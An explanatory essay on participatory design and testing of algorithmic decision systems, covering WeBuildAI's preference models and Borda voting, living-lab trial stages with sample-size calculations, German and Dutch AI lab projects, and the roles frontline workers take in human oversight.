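The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices, using a method that Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had applied to dilemmas about self-driving cars. The method assumes that a person scores an option by multiplying each feature by a personal weight and adding up the results. It also assumes that the score varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that the person prefers option X to option Z is then:

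P(X preferred to Z) = Φ(β · (X − Z))

X and Z are the two options' lists of features, β is the person's list of weights, and β · (X − Z) is the difference between the two average scores. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts that difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50 per cent, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100 per cent. Each score has a variance of one half, so the difference between two scores has a variance of one and needs no further scaling.

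For example, suppose a dispatcher's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, where 60 minutes and a 60 per cent poverty rate each count as 1. Pantry X is 30 minutes away in an area with 36 per cent poverty, so its score is −2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.8. Pantry Z is 12 minutes away in an area with 12 per cent poverty, so its score is −2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. The difference is 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the dispatcher can be expected to choose X over Z about 73 times in 100.

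To fit the model, the computer searches for the weights β that make the person's actual choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log Φ(β · (chosen − rejected)) over all the pairs. Any local maximum of this sum is also the global maximum, which makes the search quick. In simulations with ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that weights learned from 30 comparisons per person led to the correct group decision 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for 100 comparisons.

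The food-rescue team tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs per person. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of choices and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Seven of the fitted models reached 90 per cent or more, but the worst reached 56 per cent, little better than chance. The test favoured the fitted models because they had also been fitted to choices between pairs. Participants also saw graphs of both models without being told which was which, and ten of 15 said the fitted model represented them better.

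A single weight per feature cannot express every view. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, but a weight on size can only make the score rise or fall as size increases. The researchers tried adding squared terms, which captured these preferences but slightly reduced overall accuracy, because the model then had to estimate more weights from each person's few answers.

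### How the models vote

For each new donation, every personal model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, each ranking gives m − k points to the option in position k, and the option with the most points in total wins. The table applies this to an invented vote by three caseworkers on which of four benefit applications to handle first, so first place earns three points and last place earns none.

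| | Eviction notice | Newborn child | Missing payslip | Change of address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Caseworker 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Caseworker 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The family with the newborn comes first, although two of the three caseworkers ranked the application with the eviction notice highest. This happens because the Borda count rewards options that everyone ranks high. If the agency counted caseworker 1's vote twice, the two applications would tie at nine points, so the weight given to each caseworker can matter as much as the votes.

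The food-rescue participants set those weights themselves. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the vote to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so each of the three staff members had about 15 per cent of the total vote and each of the eight recipient representatives had 3 per cent.

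*Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, gives a technical reason for choosing the Borda count. Personal models make mistakes, but these are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart. A one-point margin, as in the caseworkers' vote, gives little protection against such a reversal.

The system showed the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with each one's Borda score and its average rank in each group, and the dispatcher chose which one received the donation. Almost all participants welcomed this, because dispatchers know things that are not in the data. One staff member gave the example of somebody at a recipient organisation who loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

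### What changed in the allocations

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018, and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions and with a random choice among eligible recipients. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every organisation receives the same number of donations, to 100, when one organisation receives them all.

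| | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without longer journeys. Choosing at random spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas. These results suggest that a collectively built rule can work, but they come from a simulation, in which no dispatcher could reject a recommendation and no volunteer could decline a trip. The researchers also did not compare their algorithm with one designed without participants, so they cannot tell whether participation produced the improvement. A programmer working alone could have written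 a rule that favours organisations that are in poor areas and have waited a long time, and it might have performed just as well.

The evidence that participation changed what people knew is stronger. The staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether she had mostly heard from volunteers who complained. Most participants came to view the organisation more favourably, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to food access, income and poverty.

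### What choices between pairs leave out

The way researchers ask a question affects the answer. When one of the food-rescue staff compared pairs, she thought about daily operations, and her fitted model emphasised travel time. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She chose the fitted model as closer to what mattered in practice, though she liked that her written rule could push her beyond operational thinking. A participant from a recipient organisation kept the rule he had written, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should start from principles. Using both methods at least lets people see such a conflict and decide what to do about it.

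Some aims cannot be expressed by choosing between two cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse priorities that concern a whole rule, such as keeping harm from falling disproportionately on one group. For example, a caseworker may want delays to fall evenly across a city's districts. If she has to choose between one applicant from the north and one from the south, she cannot apply that aim without knowing who else is waiting. They prove that the most strongly rule-wide priorities cannot be detected from pairwise answers, even if the developer suspects that they exist. The food-rescue team had a partial remedy because its comparisons included the time since an organisation's last donation, which reflects some of the history of the whole allocation.

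Forced choices also hide indecision. A caseworker torn between a family facing eviction and a family with a newborn may pick one almost at random, and the fitted model will treat her answer as a preference. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. An "I can't decide" button is easy to add, and the pairs on which caseworkers press it are worth discussing.

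### What averages hide

Combining people's answers can hide disagreement between them. The simplest method is to average everyone's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with the models of 1.3 million people. Suppose two thirds of a group give recipient size a weight of +1, one third give it −1, and nobody cares about anything else. The average is +1/3. Since only the order of the scores matters, a weight of +1/3 produces the same ranking as +1, so the minority loses every comparison, for this donation and every later one.

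In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for rules that an organisation uses repeatedly: a group that makes up a third of the voters should agree with the ranking of at least a third of all pairs in the long run. They prove that a different average, the angular mean, can meet this standard if the features of the cases are spread evenly in every direction. It treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to them all. In the example, this direction lies 60 degrees from the majority and 120 degrees from the minority, so they agree with its ranking of two thirds and one third of pairs respectively. But it puts most of the weight on another feature, about which neither group had expressed a view. The standard is also modest, since a random ranking would agree with anyone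 on half of all pairs.

When Baharav and colleagues re-analysed 19 of the food-rescue models, five methods of combining them, including the ordinary average and the Borda count, gave nearly the same results because the participants were so similar. The results diverged when the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most disagreement. On similarly reduced data about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, the ordinary average gave some voters less than half of what the standard entitles them to. An agency can therefore first measure how much its workers' weights differ, and consider the method of combining them only if they differ a lot.

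Even a well-chosen average leaves out people's reasons. In the caseworkers' vote, caseworker 3 might have put the eviction notice last because she knew that the housing office pays rent arrears within a day. The Borda count would include her score of zero but not her reason for it. If she had explained her reason in a meeting, her colleagues could have changed their minds, or told her that the housing office had stopped doing so. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects more broadly to WeBuildAI and similar methods, arguing that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance of an algorithm. Participants in WeBuildAI could set the weights in the matching rule, but the organisation decided whether to introduce an algorithm.

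People can at least find out what happened to their votes. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting process in which a committee of citizens sets some of the allocation rule's parameters before the rule is run. Each participant then receives a receipt showing how the rule spent their virtual budget. A similar receipt could show each caseworker the cases where the collective ranking differed most from their own, giving them something specific to challenge.

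### Seeing a trade-off before setting it

A group can also decide on weights by using an interactive prototype to change a setting and watch the consequences together. Noothout and van Kemenade describe one such prototype in *A design approach towards participatory machine learning*. Their design studio built it in nine days with Kars Alfrink of Delft University of Technology. Camera cars in Amsterdam patrol the streets for parking violations. The designers imagined using them to detect wrongly deposited rubbish too, with municipal workers checking each report before a cleaning crew went out.

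The prototype, the Vision Model Macroscope, has one main control, a slider that sets the minimum confidence score for reporting a detection. Imagine that the cars detect 200 objects, of which 120 are piles of rubbish. With the slider set low, the system might report 180 objects, including 115 of the piles, and workers would check 65 false alarms. With the slider set high, it might report 90 objects, including 85 of the piles. Workers would then check only five false alarms, but 35 piles would stay on the street.

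A diagram shows how moving the slider changes the reviewers' workload. Maps of three neighbourhoods show what share of the system's reports are correct and what share of the real rubbish it reports, so participants can see whether one area fares worse than another. They can also look at individual photographs. The designers intended the prototype for groups of citizens, municipal workers and engineers gathered around a tablet with a facilitator.

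The workload display is probably the most useful part for workers, because a manager who chooses a low limit is also deciding how many false alarms workers will have to check. But the slider opens only one of the four choices to discussion. Somebody else has already decided what counts as rubbish, which images to use and which labels are correct. The prototype also relies on knowing the right answer for every detection, which is feasible for photographs of bin bags but much harder for sick leave or internships, where caseworkers may disagree. The rubbish-detection service was speculative, and Alfrink was still running a field study with the prototype when the designers described it.

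### Criteria from the people whom a system assesses

Deciding who deserves help involves value judgments, and workers are not the only people entitled to make them. Ahrweiler's *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025) collects research from a project on how welfare systems in nine countries, including Estonia, Germany, India and Nigeria, select who receives a service. The project starts from the observation that any selection must favour some applicants over others, and that ideas about who is needy or deserving vary between cultures. If so, an agency cannot simply adopt weights that people in another country have agreed on.

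The case studies in Ahrweiler's project involve different groups. One chapter examines algorithms and the specialists who deliver unemployment services in Estonia, another reports participatory action research in Catalonia, and a third explores criteria for asylum procedures in Germany with refugees and their supporters. The project also held co-design sessions with vulnerable groups in what it calls safe spaces, hosted by monastic communities. WeBuildAI, by comparison, gave no vote to the people who ate the food. The division of work in Ahrweiler's project also suits the order of the choices described here. Social scientists led the first volume, on how assessment works in each country, and computer scientists lead a second, on participatory modelling.

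### Instructions and test cases for language models

WeBuildAI predates the large language models that public employees now use to work with case files. A system built on such a model has no short list of weights that workers could vote on. Developers steer it largely through written instructions and check its behaviour on test cases, so workers can contribute in the language they already use at work. In a Danish job centre, one instruction might be to leave the request for medical records to the caseworker whenever a jobseeker is about to be discharged from psychiatric hospital.

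The casebook of hard cases can supply the tests. Developers run the system on anonymised cases, and caseworkers compare its advice with the decisions and reasons they recorded. They need to repeat this whenever the instructions or the underlying model change. An instruction that reads well may still fail, for example if the hospital is mentioned only in a scanned letter that the system misreads. Instructions and test cases serve much the same purpose as the handwritten rules and the pairs in WeBuildAI, where people stated a principle and then found out whether they agreed with its results.

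Researchers who study how to elicit preferences are also turning to text. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, in writing and through structured questions, and using those priorities to interpret their choices between cases. This would let the caseworker state that delays should fall evenly across districts, which no choice between two cases could reveal. Their analysis also applies to language models, which developers commonly train on people's choices between two answers.

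Procaccia describes generative social choice, a method that combines written opinions instead of weights. Participants answer a survey in their own words. A language model then estimates how satisfied each person would be with a given statement, and drafts new statements that a group of a chosen size would support. For a group of three, it looks for the statement that makes the third-most-satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Caseworkers could use this method to draft instructions, including a separate one for a minority whose view an average would have erased. Because the model only predicts their satisfaction, the caseworkers would have to read the drafts and confirm that they agree.

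## Testing in a living lab

A casebook of hard cases can show whether a system gives the advice that caseworkers would give. It cannot show what happens when forty caseworkers use the system on a Monday morning with a backlog. A living lab tests the system in the workplace, and it does so in stages, so that few real cases depend on the system until workers and developers know how it behaves. For the software that sorts benefit applications, a full cycle might look like this:

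| Step | What workers do | What the lab measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agree aims and stopping rules | Negotiate the aims and say what should halt the test | Nothing yet, but the group chooses the measures and limits |
| Measure the current work | Log their time and recheck a sample of one another's decisions | Errors by type, handling time, workload, complaints |
| Try a demonstrator | Work through old or invented cases and criticise the prototype | Misunderstandings, time per task, trouble with equipment |
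| Shadow running | Decide real cases without seeing the output, then examine disagreements | The system's errors and the staff's errors, by type and client group |
| Limited live use | Use the system on a small share of cases and give reasons for overrides | Overrides, errors nobody caught, time including later corrections, workload, complaints |
| Joint review | Interpret the figures and add incidents that the figures miss | Differences from the original measurements |
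| Decide to change, extend or stop | Vote or advise, as agreed at the start | Whether the results are within the limits |

The projects described below each cover only part of this cycle.

### Before the system handles real cases

The people who set a project's aims also decide what counts as success. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a conversational assistant meant to let machine operators pass on their know-how. Factory management started the project to raise production and shorten training. The researchers involved operators throughout, but management had already chosen those aims. A living lab can add the workers' aims and measure each one separately. In the benefit office, management might want payments made within five days. Caseworkers might want a limit on how many difficult cases each person handles, because software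 that takes over the easy applications leaves them with a harder mix of cases.

The group should write the stopping rules before it has any results, since people who have spent a year on a project tend to see every bad result as fixable. The office might pause the test whenever the software wrongly holds up a payment to someone with no other income, and end it if caseworkers' hours stay above their earlier level for a month. The group also needs to specify who can invoke the rules. It could let any caseworker pause the test and require the whole group to agree before it restarts.

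Measuring the current work often takes longer than planners expect because the organisation has never recorded the relevant details. At the German car-textile maker AUNDE, machine operators bond three layers of material with a gas flame. Hanau, Hansen-Ampah and Link (2025), in *Humanzentrierte KI in der Produktion*, report that the temperature of the hall was known to affect the bond, but the firm had not recorded it systematically, and nobody could reconstruct afterwards which machine settings an operator had chosen. Office records have similar gaps. Software may log when a caseworker closes a file but not the three telephone calls that followed. Staff also make mistakes, so a second caseworker should judge a sample of files afresh. Otherwise the lab will compare the system's decisions with staff decisions that it wrongly assumes are all correct.

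A demonstrator can be very rough. For three days in May 2021, six male operators in the factory project explained to an assistant how they had solved problems, while a researcher supplied its replies. Noise interfered with speech, the headsets became uncomfortable after long use, and the operators needed shorter exchanges. A language model could now replace the researcher, but it would not make the headsets more comfortable. The test was large enough to find these obstacles but far too small to show whether the assistant would raise production.

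### Shadow running

In shadow running, the software processes real cases while staff decide them as usual, and its output affects nobody. Caseworkers should not see the output before they decide, because it may influence their decisions and make them agree with the software more often than they would have independently.

The lab then collects the cases in which the software and the caseworker differed. Two other caseworkers judge each case without knowing which answer came from the software, because the original caseworker may have been wrong. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, in case the software has reproduced the staff's habitual errors. The lab classifies each error by type, because delaying a valid application, paying an invalid one and rejecting someone who qualifies do different kinds of harm, and a single error rate would not show which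 of them the software causes.

Testing on old files is cheaper but less informative than testing in a living lab. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system for British planning offices, which must publish application documents but protect the personal data in them. The system lists details that may need blacking out, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. The developers built a prototype between April and July 2025 and evaluated it on 440 documents that planners had already processed. The median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92 per cent of the suggestions. A pilot at four local authorities began that autumn, but these figures come from the controlled evaluation.

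The acceptance rate measures how often users agreed with the system, not how often it was right. The system found 97 per cent of names and 92 per cent of signatures, but an officer who works down its list can only accept or reject what is there, so the acceptance rate does not count the items it missed. To find these, a live test needs a second officer to search some of the finished documents from scratch. A single planner usually supplied each "correct" answer, so some of the apparent errors may be the planner's.

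Even a long period of shadow running cannot show how caseworkers will respond to the output once they see it. It also cannot show what an extra check would have found in an application that the software would have held back, because the office paid that application as usual.

### Limited live use and joint review

The benefit office could start by using the software live on one application in ten, chosen at random, and handle the rest in the usual way. If caseworkers picked the applications themselves, they might choose easy ones, and the software would look better than it is. When effects spill over to the other applications, for instance because a caseworker applies a habit learned from the software to all her files, the lab can instead assign the software to whole teams or to alternate weeks.

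Caseworkers record each override with a reason, ideally from a short list with room for a comment. The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself, because a fall may mean either that the developers have improved the system or that caseworkers have stopped checking it. To tell which, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of both the accepted and the overridden recommendations. Complaints and appeals can take months to arrive, so the lab has to keep counting them after the live period ends.

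At the joint review, caseworkers, developers, managers and clients' representatives look at the same figures. Caseworkers can explain causes that the log doesn't record, such as a misleading letter to applicants that led to a week of overrides. If the group decides to change the system, the new version goes back to shadow running on fresh cases, because the earlier results apply only to the old version. Extending the system to another office also counts as a new test, because that office has its own clients and record-keeping habits.

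### How many cases are enough

Suppose the office wants to be sure that the software makes fewer than one error in 100 applications. If its true error rate is p and errors occur independently, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lab needs enough cases for that probability to fall to 5 per cent or less when p is 1 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The lab needs 299 cases without a single error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. With one error, it needs 473 cases for the same confidence, and with two it needs 628. It has to choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

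These numbers are manageable for the caseload as a whole but not for small groups within it. If 2 per cent of applicants have just left psychiatric hospital, a random sample of 300 applications will contain about six of theirs. If the software is wrong in one in five such cases, it still has a 26 per cent chance of getting all six right (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Six correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 39 per cent.

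The problem would not show in the overall error rate either. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent for most applicants and 20 per cent for the small group, the combined rate is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.89 per cent. The software would meet the office's limit even though it was wrong for one in five people in the group.

If a group makes up 2 per cent of applications, a random sample would need nearly 15,000 to include 299 from that group. The lab can check fewer by reviewing every application from the group and only some of the others, then weighting the results by each group's share of the caseload. Caseworkers can say which groups to look for. A small office may still receive too few cases. The smallest authority in the British planning pilot receives about 2,000 applications a year, so it would receive about 40 from the group each year and need more than seven years to reach 299. Such an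 office can pool its cases with other offices or have people decide that group's applications.

Errors also tend to cluster by caseworker, which reduces the information in a sample. If ten caseworkers contribute 30 cases each, the cases from each caseworker resemble one another. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per caseworker and ρ measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical cases. With ρ at only 0.05, the divisor is 2.45, and the 300 cases provide about as much information as 122 independent ones.

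### WIRKsam's twelve cases

WIRKsam is a German research centre for AI at work in the textile and lignite-mining region west of Cologne. At its launch, idw's *Competence Centre WIRKsam* (2021) put its federal funding at €14 million over five years and its goals at secure employment, attractive jobs and stronger local companies. The funded period ran from November 2021 to October 2026. Specialists in ergonomics, computer science and psychology worked with companies on the twelve cases that Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *Look*, list:

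| Kind of work | Cases |
|---|---|
| Setting machines and controlling processes | Yarn for implantable medical textiles; three-dimensional textiles; variability in fabric production |
| Planning and forecasting | Demand forecasts to reduce stock; production control in metalworking; process planning in machine assembly; categorisation and planning of cutting scrap |
| Inspection and wear | Quality control with classification of error types; automotive filters; wear of press felts |
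| Skills and manual work | Skill development in metal forming; robot-assisted production of fibre composites |

The project developed its systems in repeated rounds, using a living lab and demonstrators. Some demonstrators were also used to explain the project to outsiders. Fraunhofer FIT's *WIRKsam Competence Centre* describes an immersive showcase in which visitors experience a planned workplace without travelling to the company. Another demonstrator, for the composites firm Airconcept, appeared at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2025. According to Fraunhofer FIT's *Work & AI*, staff often wonder whether AI will help them or eventually replace them, and the demonstrators respond to that uncertainty. Workers who sand the parts are more likely than trade fair visitors to notice what a sanding robot gets wrong.

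In the medical-textile case, many settings affect yarn quality, and much of the knowledge about them is in the operator's head. The team wanted to put that knowledge into a form others could follow and use it to help tune the machine. The AUNDE system takes a similar approach. A model predicts the bonded fabric's quality from machine, quality and environmental data, and an algorithm then searches for the best settings. The operator sees these as recommendations and checks whether they are plausible.

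Such a system changes the operator's job even if it works perfectly. Schiffer and colleagues note that operators may feel less competent when software chooses the settings, or more valued because the software depends on what they know. At AUNDE, the planned system would reduce paperwork but require operators to enter some data by hand, such as an order's start and end times. Hanau and colleagues leave open whether the same workers could take on all the additional demands.

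A metalworking company holds a weekly meeting to adjust its production plan to the available materials, machines and skilled workers. The planned system would project the consequences of each change. In their discussion of psychology, however, Schiffer and colleagues describe the same system as helping with shift scheduling and task assignment, with the AI deciding how to coordinate employees. They ask whether employees would find its decisions fair and whether they would prefer a person to make them. If the software assigns shifts instead of only informing the meeting, it becomes algorithmic management, and the people working those shifts also need to take part in the test.

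The company GKD makes metal-mesh filters for car exhaust systems, and its customer requires every one to be flawless. An inspector looks at many hundreds in an eight-hour shift. In *Anomaly Detection in Metal-Textile Industries*, Elsen, Ferrein and Schiffer (2025) found that a fully automatic camera system could not reach the required accuracy, so their system passes the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to the inspector. Two neural networks process each picture, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output for flawless filters. A large difference between their outputs suggests a fault.

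Under this division, the inspector rechecks only the filters that the system flags, and so can clear a good filter flagged by mistake but will not catch a faulty one that the system passes. Shadow running would be unusually easy here because inspectors already check every filter. The 299 cases would take less than a shift, but a limit of 1 per cent is far too loose for a customer who accepts no faults. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 passed filters is faulty, GKD would need to check about 30,000 passed filters and find no faults.

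### How far WIRKsam got towards measured effects

Schiffer and colleagues end mainly with research questions about acceptance, openness and trust, along with practical lessons such as the need for good data. Later in 2025, Hanau and colleagues explained that firmer results were missing for Airconcept and AUNDE because the funded project did not include productive use of the systems. They modelled how jobs and skills would probably change, based on observations of the existing work, workshops with employees and three expert interviews per case.

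Hanau and colleagues estimate the time saved only for Airconcept, where seven skilled workers make carbon fibre parts, including rear wings for sports cars. Finishing a wing takes three to four hours of tiring work under a respirator hood. A robot would sand the wing and look for faults, and the workers would judge the result and plan the remaining steps. According to the estimate, this could save a little over two working weeks a year. But the firm makes about 20 wings a year, so finishing them takes only 60 to 80 hours, or about two weeks. The estimate therefore seems to leave no time for the painting, polishing and checking that people would still do, unless it is based on higher output or includes savings elsewhere.

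WIRKsam collected useful evidence about the conditions for participation by surveying 182 employees at eight of the companies and asking its own researchers to assess the same workforces. Employees rated their knowledge of AI as low, and the researchers somewhat underestimated employees' fears. A team can misread a company's employees even after working with them for two years, which is a good reason to run an anonymous survey before any joint review.

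Siegl (2026), in *Abschlussveranstaltung des Projektes WIRKsam*, announced a closing event for 8 September 2026 that would present project results, live demonstrations and a successor network. The two cases that Hanau and colleagues describe reached the point in the cycle of prototypes and reasoned forecasts. Measuring errors, overrides or workload in normal production would have required a further stage.

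In *Produktiv und zufrieden mit KI-basierter Assistenz?*, Willemsen, Kranz and colleagues (2025) report on KI-LIAS, another German project. They analysed two jobs at a gear pump manufacturer before and after it introduced assistance systems that employees had helped to develop. In final assembly, a tablet now guided each step. The work became easier to follow but involved less planning and communication. Workers also had less autonomy, because the order system recorded each job automatically and they could no longer bypass the tablet. In quality control, software detected trends in the measurements and suggested remedies. Machine operators gained scope for action because they could now correct some faults that they had previously referred to a colleague.

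The assembly result suggests that workers can take part in a three-year project and still end up with less control over their work. The evidence is limited, though. For each job, the researchers observed and interviewed two people beforehand and only one afterwards, during the introductory phase. The assembly system also lacked a planned function for adapting instructions to a worker's experience.

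### Who takes part and who decides in other labs

Organisations use the name "lab" for arrangements that give workers very different roles. The car-parts maker Continental Automotive set up an AI Living Lab to speed up the adoption and scaling of AI tools for its employees. According to *Corporate AI living labs*, the concept is also meant to increase employees' productivity and satisfaction. The people running a lab with this purpose can find out which tools employees like, but they have little reason to look for evidence that a tool should be withdrawn.

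The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative associated with the OECD, launched an AI Living Lab in 2022. *AI Living Lab Report* (2025) explains that the lab was meant to publish examples of AI in the workplace, which people could compare with the partnership's principles for fair work. The lab was designed to start discussions and had no system to test.

The Dutch ELSA labs, named after the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, bring together researchers, companies, citizens and governments. NL AIC's *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2023) describes some as physical places and others as virtual research communities. The labs work on subjects such as health care, defence, and poverty and debt. Participants at a 2024 conference criticised the labs for tending to focus on single applications and overlook wider concerns, such as the deskilling of workers.

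The Dutch research organisation TNO runs a lab that advises public bodies on particular systems. TNO's *AI Oversight Lab* describes an assessment for the municipality of Nissewaard, which used an algorithm to select possible cases of benefit fraud. The lab interviewed municipal staff and the developer, and examined whether the model was verifiable, behaved as intended and fitted how the municipality worked. It concluded that the municipality could not use the algorithm responsibly at that time, and the municipality stopped using it. For the immigration service, the lab brought together inspectors, managers and developers to look for bias in a model that flags possible violations by recognised sponsors.

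| Lab | Who takes part | Who decides about the system |
|---|---|---|
| WIRKsam | Researchers, companies and their employees | The company |
| Continental | The company and its employees | The company |
| Global Partnership on AI | Its working group and a public audience | Nobody, since the lab tests no system |
| ELSA labs | Researchers, companies, citizens, governments | The organisation that would use the system |
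| AI Oversight Lab | TNO's researchers, with a public body's staff, managers and developers | The public body, on the lab's advice |

The Nissewaard case is the clearest example in this group of a lab's findings ending the use of a system. The lab could not order this, but it was outside the municipality and had a specific question to answer. None of these arrangements gives workers a vote just because it is called a "lab". To get one, workers need to secure it when the group agrees on the aims and stopping rules.

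### Why a successful trial can mislead

Some trials succeed because volunteers are often more confident with technology and more patient with its faults than their colleagues. A lab can choose whom to invite by lot, give everyone paid time to take part, and record how many refuse and why. It should also compare the volunteers' speed and error rates before the trial with those of other staff. The same bias can arise when whole organisations volunteer. The British planning pilot includes rural, urban and industrial areas, but Malmqvist and Barber relied on a calculator of expected savings to win managers' support, so offices with unconvinced managers may be missing.

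Participants in a trial also get more help than later users will. A developer in the next room can fix a fault within hours, whereas the ordinary help desk may take a week. This difference matters because people interviewed in the KI-LIAS project said that faults can cause stress and turn employees against a system. The lab can log every hour of support and run the last few weeks with only the help the organisation intends to keep paying for.

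Novelty can distort results in either direction. Some people try harder with a new tool, while others are slow until they have learned it. KI-LIAS took its second measurements during this early period. Plotting the results weekly shows whether they have settled, and a comparison group that keeps the old procedure shows whether something else, such as the number of applications, changed at the same time.

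Short trials miss effects that develop slowly. Willemsen and colleagues expect that workers may lose planning skills, or never acquire them, when a system automates part of the thinking. A two-month trial with experienced staff would not detect this, because they start with those skills. The organisation can repeat the original measurements after six and twelve months, include new recruits, and have people handle some cases without the system. It also needs to test during the busiest part of the year, when checking is most likely to suffer.

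Many pilots never lead to regular use. TNO attributes this in the Dutch public sector to limited data, a shortage of skills and uncertainty about legal obligations. For example, a pilot may have used files cleaned by hand, which nobody has time to do every week. Before live use begins, the group can ask who will supply the data, correct faults and train new staff once project funding ends. If nobody has an answer, even excellent results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in the office.

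### The burden of being studied

Every remedy for a misleading trial makes more work for the people in it. Caseworkers have to log their time, explain overrides, recheck files and attend reviews while still handling new applications. Project teams also tend to return to the caseworkers who were helpful last time.

Researchers from an ELSA lab studied AI and public safety in Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in Rotterdam, from March 2024 to June 2025. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes residents who had taken part in earlier studies and never seen the results. Such "drive-by" research gave residents good reason to distrust the next team. The researchers therefore helped the neighbourhood before they collected any data, by picking up litter, walking with neighbourhood-watch groups and baking cakes for local initiatives. They learned that residents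 valued practical help, a shared meal or possible influence on city policy more than credit in an academic paper.

Unlike Lombardijen's residents, caseworkers are employees, and they are unlikely to want help with litter. An office lab might instead provide a temporary colleague to cover a caseworker's files, or fix early on a form that she has complained about for years. Van Iersel and colleagues also warn that research data can damage the reputation of the people it describes. A lab's logs carry a similar risk for staff, because managers can easily use a record of overrides and handling times to rank caseworkers. The opening agreement should bar managers from using the logs for appraisal, set a date for deleting them, and limit how often the lab may call on the same person.

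## The oversight roles workers take on

When a living lab ends and the system goes into ordinary use, the developers and researchers leave. Human oversight, the assigned task of monitoring a system and intervening when its output or operation is wrong or harmful, then often falls to the frontline workers who already use it. How much they can achieve depends on where the organisation places them. A caseworker who must approve each payment has different powers from one who can stop payments, and can fail in different ways.

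### Necessary to a decision or able to correct it

People commonly call these positions "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by cause and effect. A person in the loop is necessary because the process produces no decision without her. The process can produce decisions without a person on the loop, and does so by default, but she can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

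A caseworker is "in the loop" if benefit software prepares a payment and waits for her to click "approve". She is "on the loop" if the software pays after 24 hours unless she stops it. The two screens might look almost the same, but when she is off sick, the first system makes no payments, while the second makes all of them, including payments to people who should not receive them.

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for corrections. A synchronous correction comes before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. For example, if a team reviews Monday's decisions on Friday and the office releases them only then, the review is synchronous. An asynchronous correction comes after the decision takes effect, so it can only improve later decisions. An anticipatory correction sets limits before the system handles the cases. These limits count as oversight, rather than ordinary design,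 only if people can watch the results and revise the limits.

These distinctions give four roles in the benefit office. The table also lists a fifth, representing colleagues in audits, which covers the system's record as a whole.

| Role | What the worker sees | What she may do | Time available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output (in the loop) | One application and the software's recommendation | Approve, change or reject it | Minutes | Approval becomes a routine click |
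| Correcting a running process (synchronous) | A list of payments about to go out, with warnings | Hold or change a payment, or stop the software | Until the payment leaves | She misses one bad payment among hundreds of good ones |
| Reviewing samples afterwards (asynchronous) | Closed files and logs | Report errors and request changes | Days or weeks | Nobody acts on her reports |
| Setting limits in advance (anticipatory) | The casebook and a record of earlier errors | Say which cases the software may not decide | Weeks, and again at each revision | A new kind of case falls outside the limits |
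| Representing colleagues in audits | Overall figures, complaints and colleagues' accounts | Question managers and press for changes | Months | She sees only the summary that management prepared |

Baum and Laux argue that approving each output is not oversight by itself, although it looks like the strongest safeguard because nothing happens without the worker. A caseworker who clicks through every recommendation takes part in the process, but she oversees it only if she also watches for faults in the software and can act on them.

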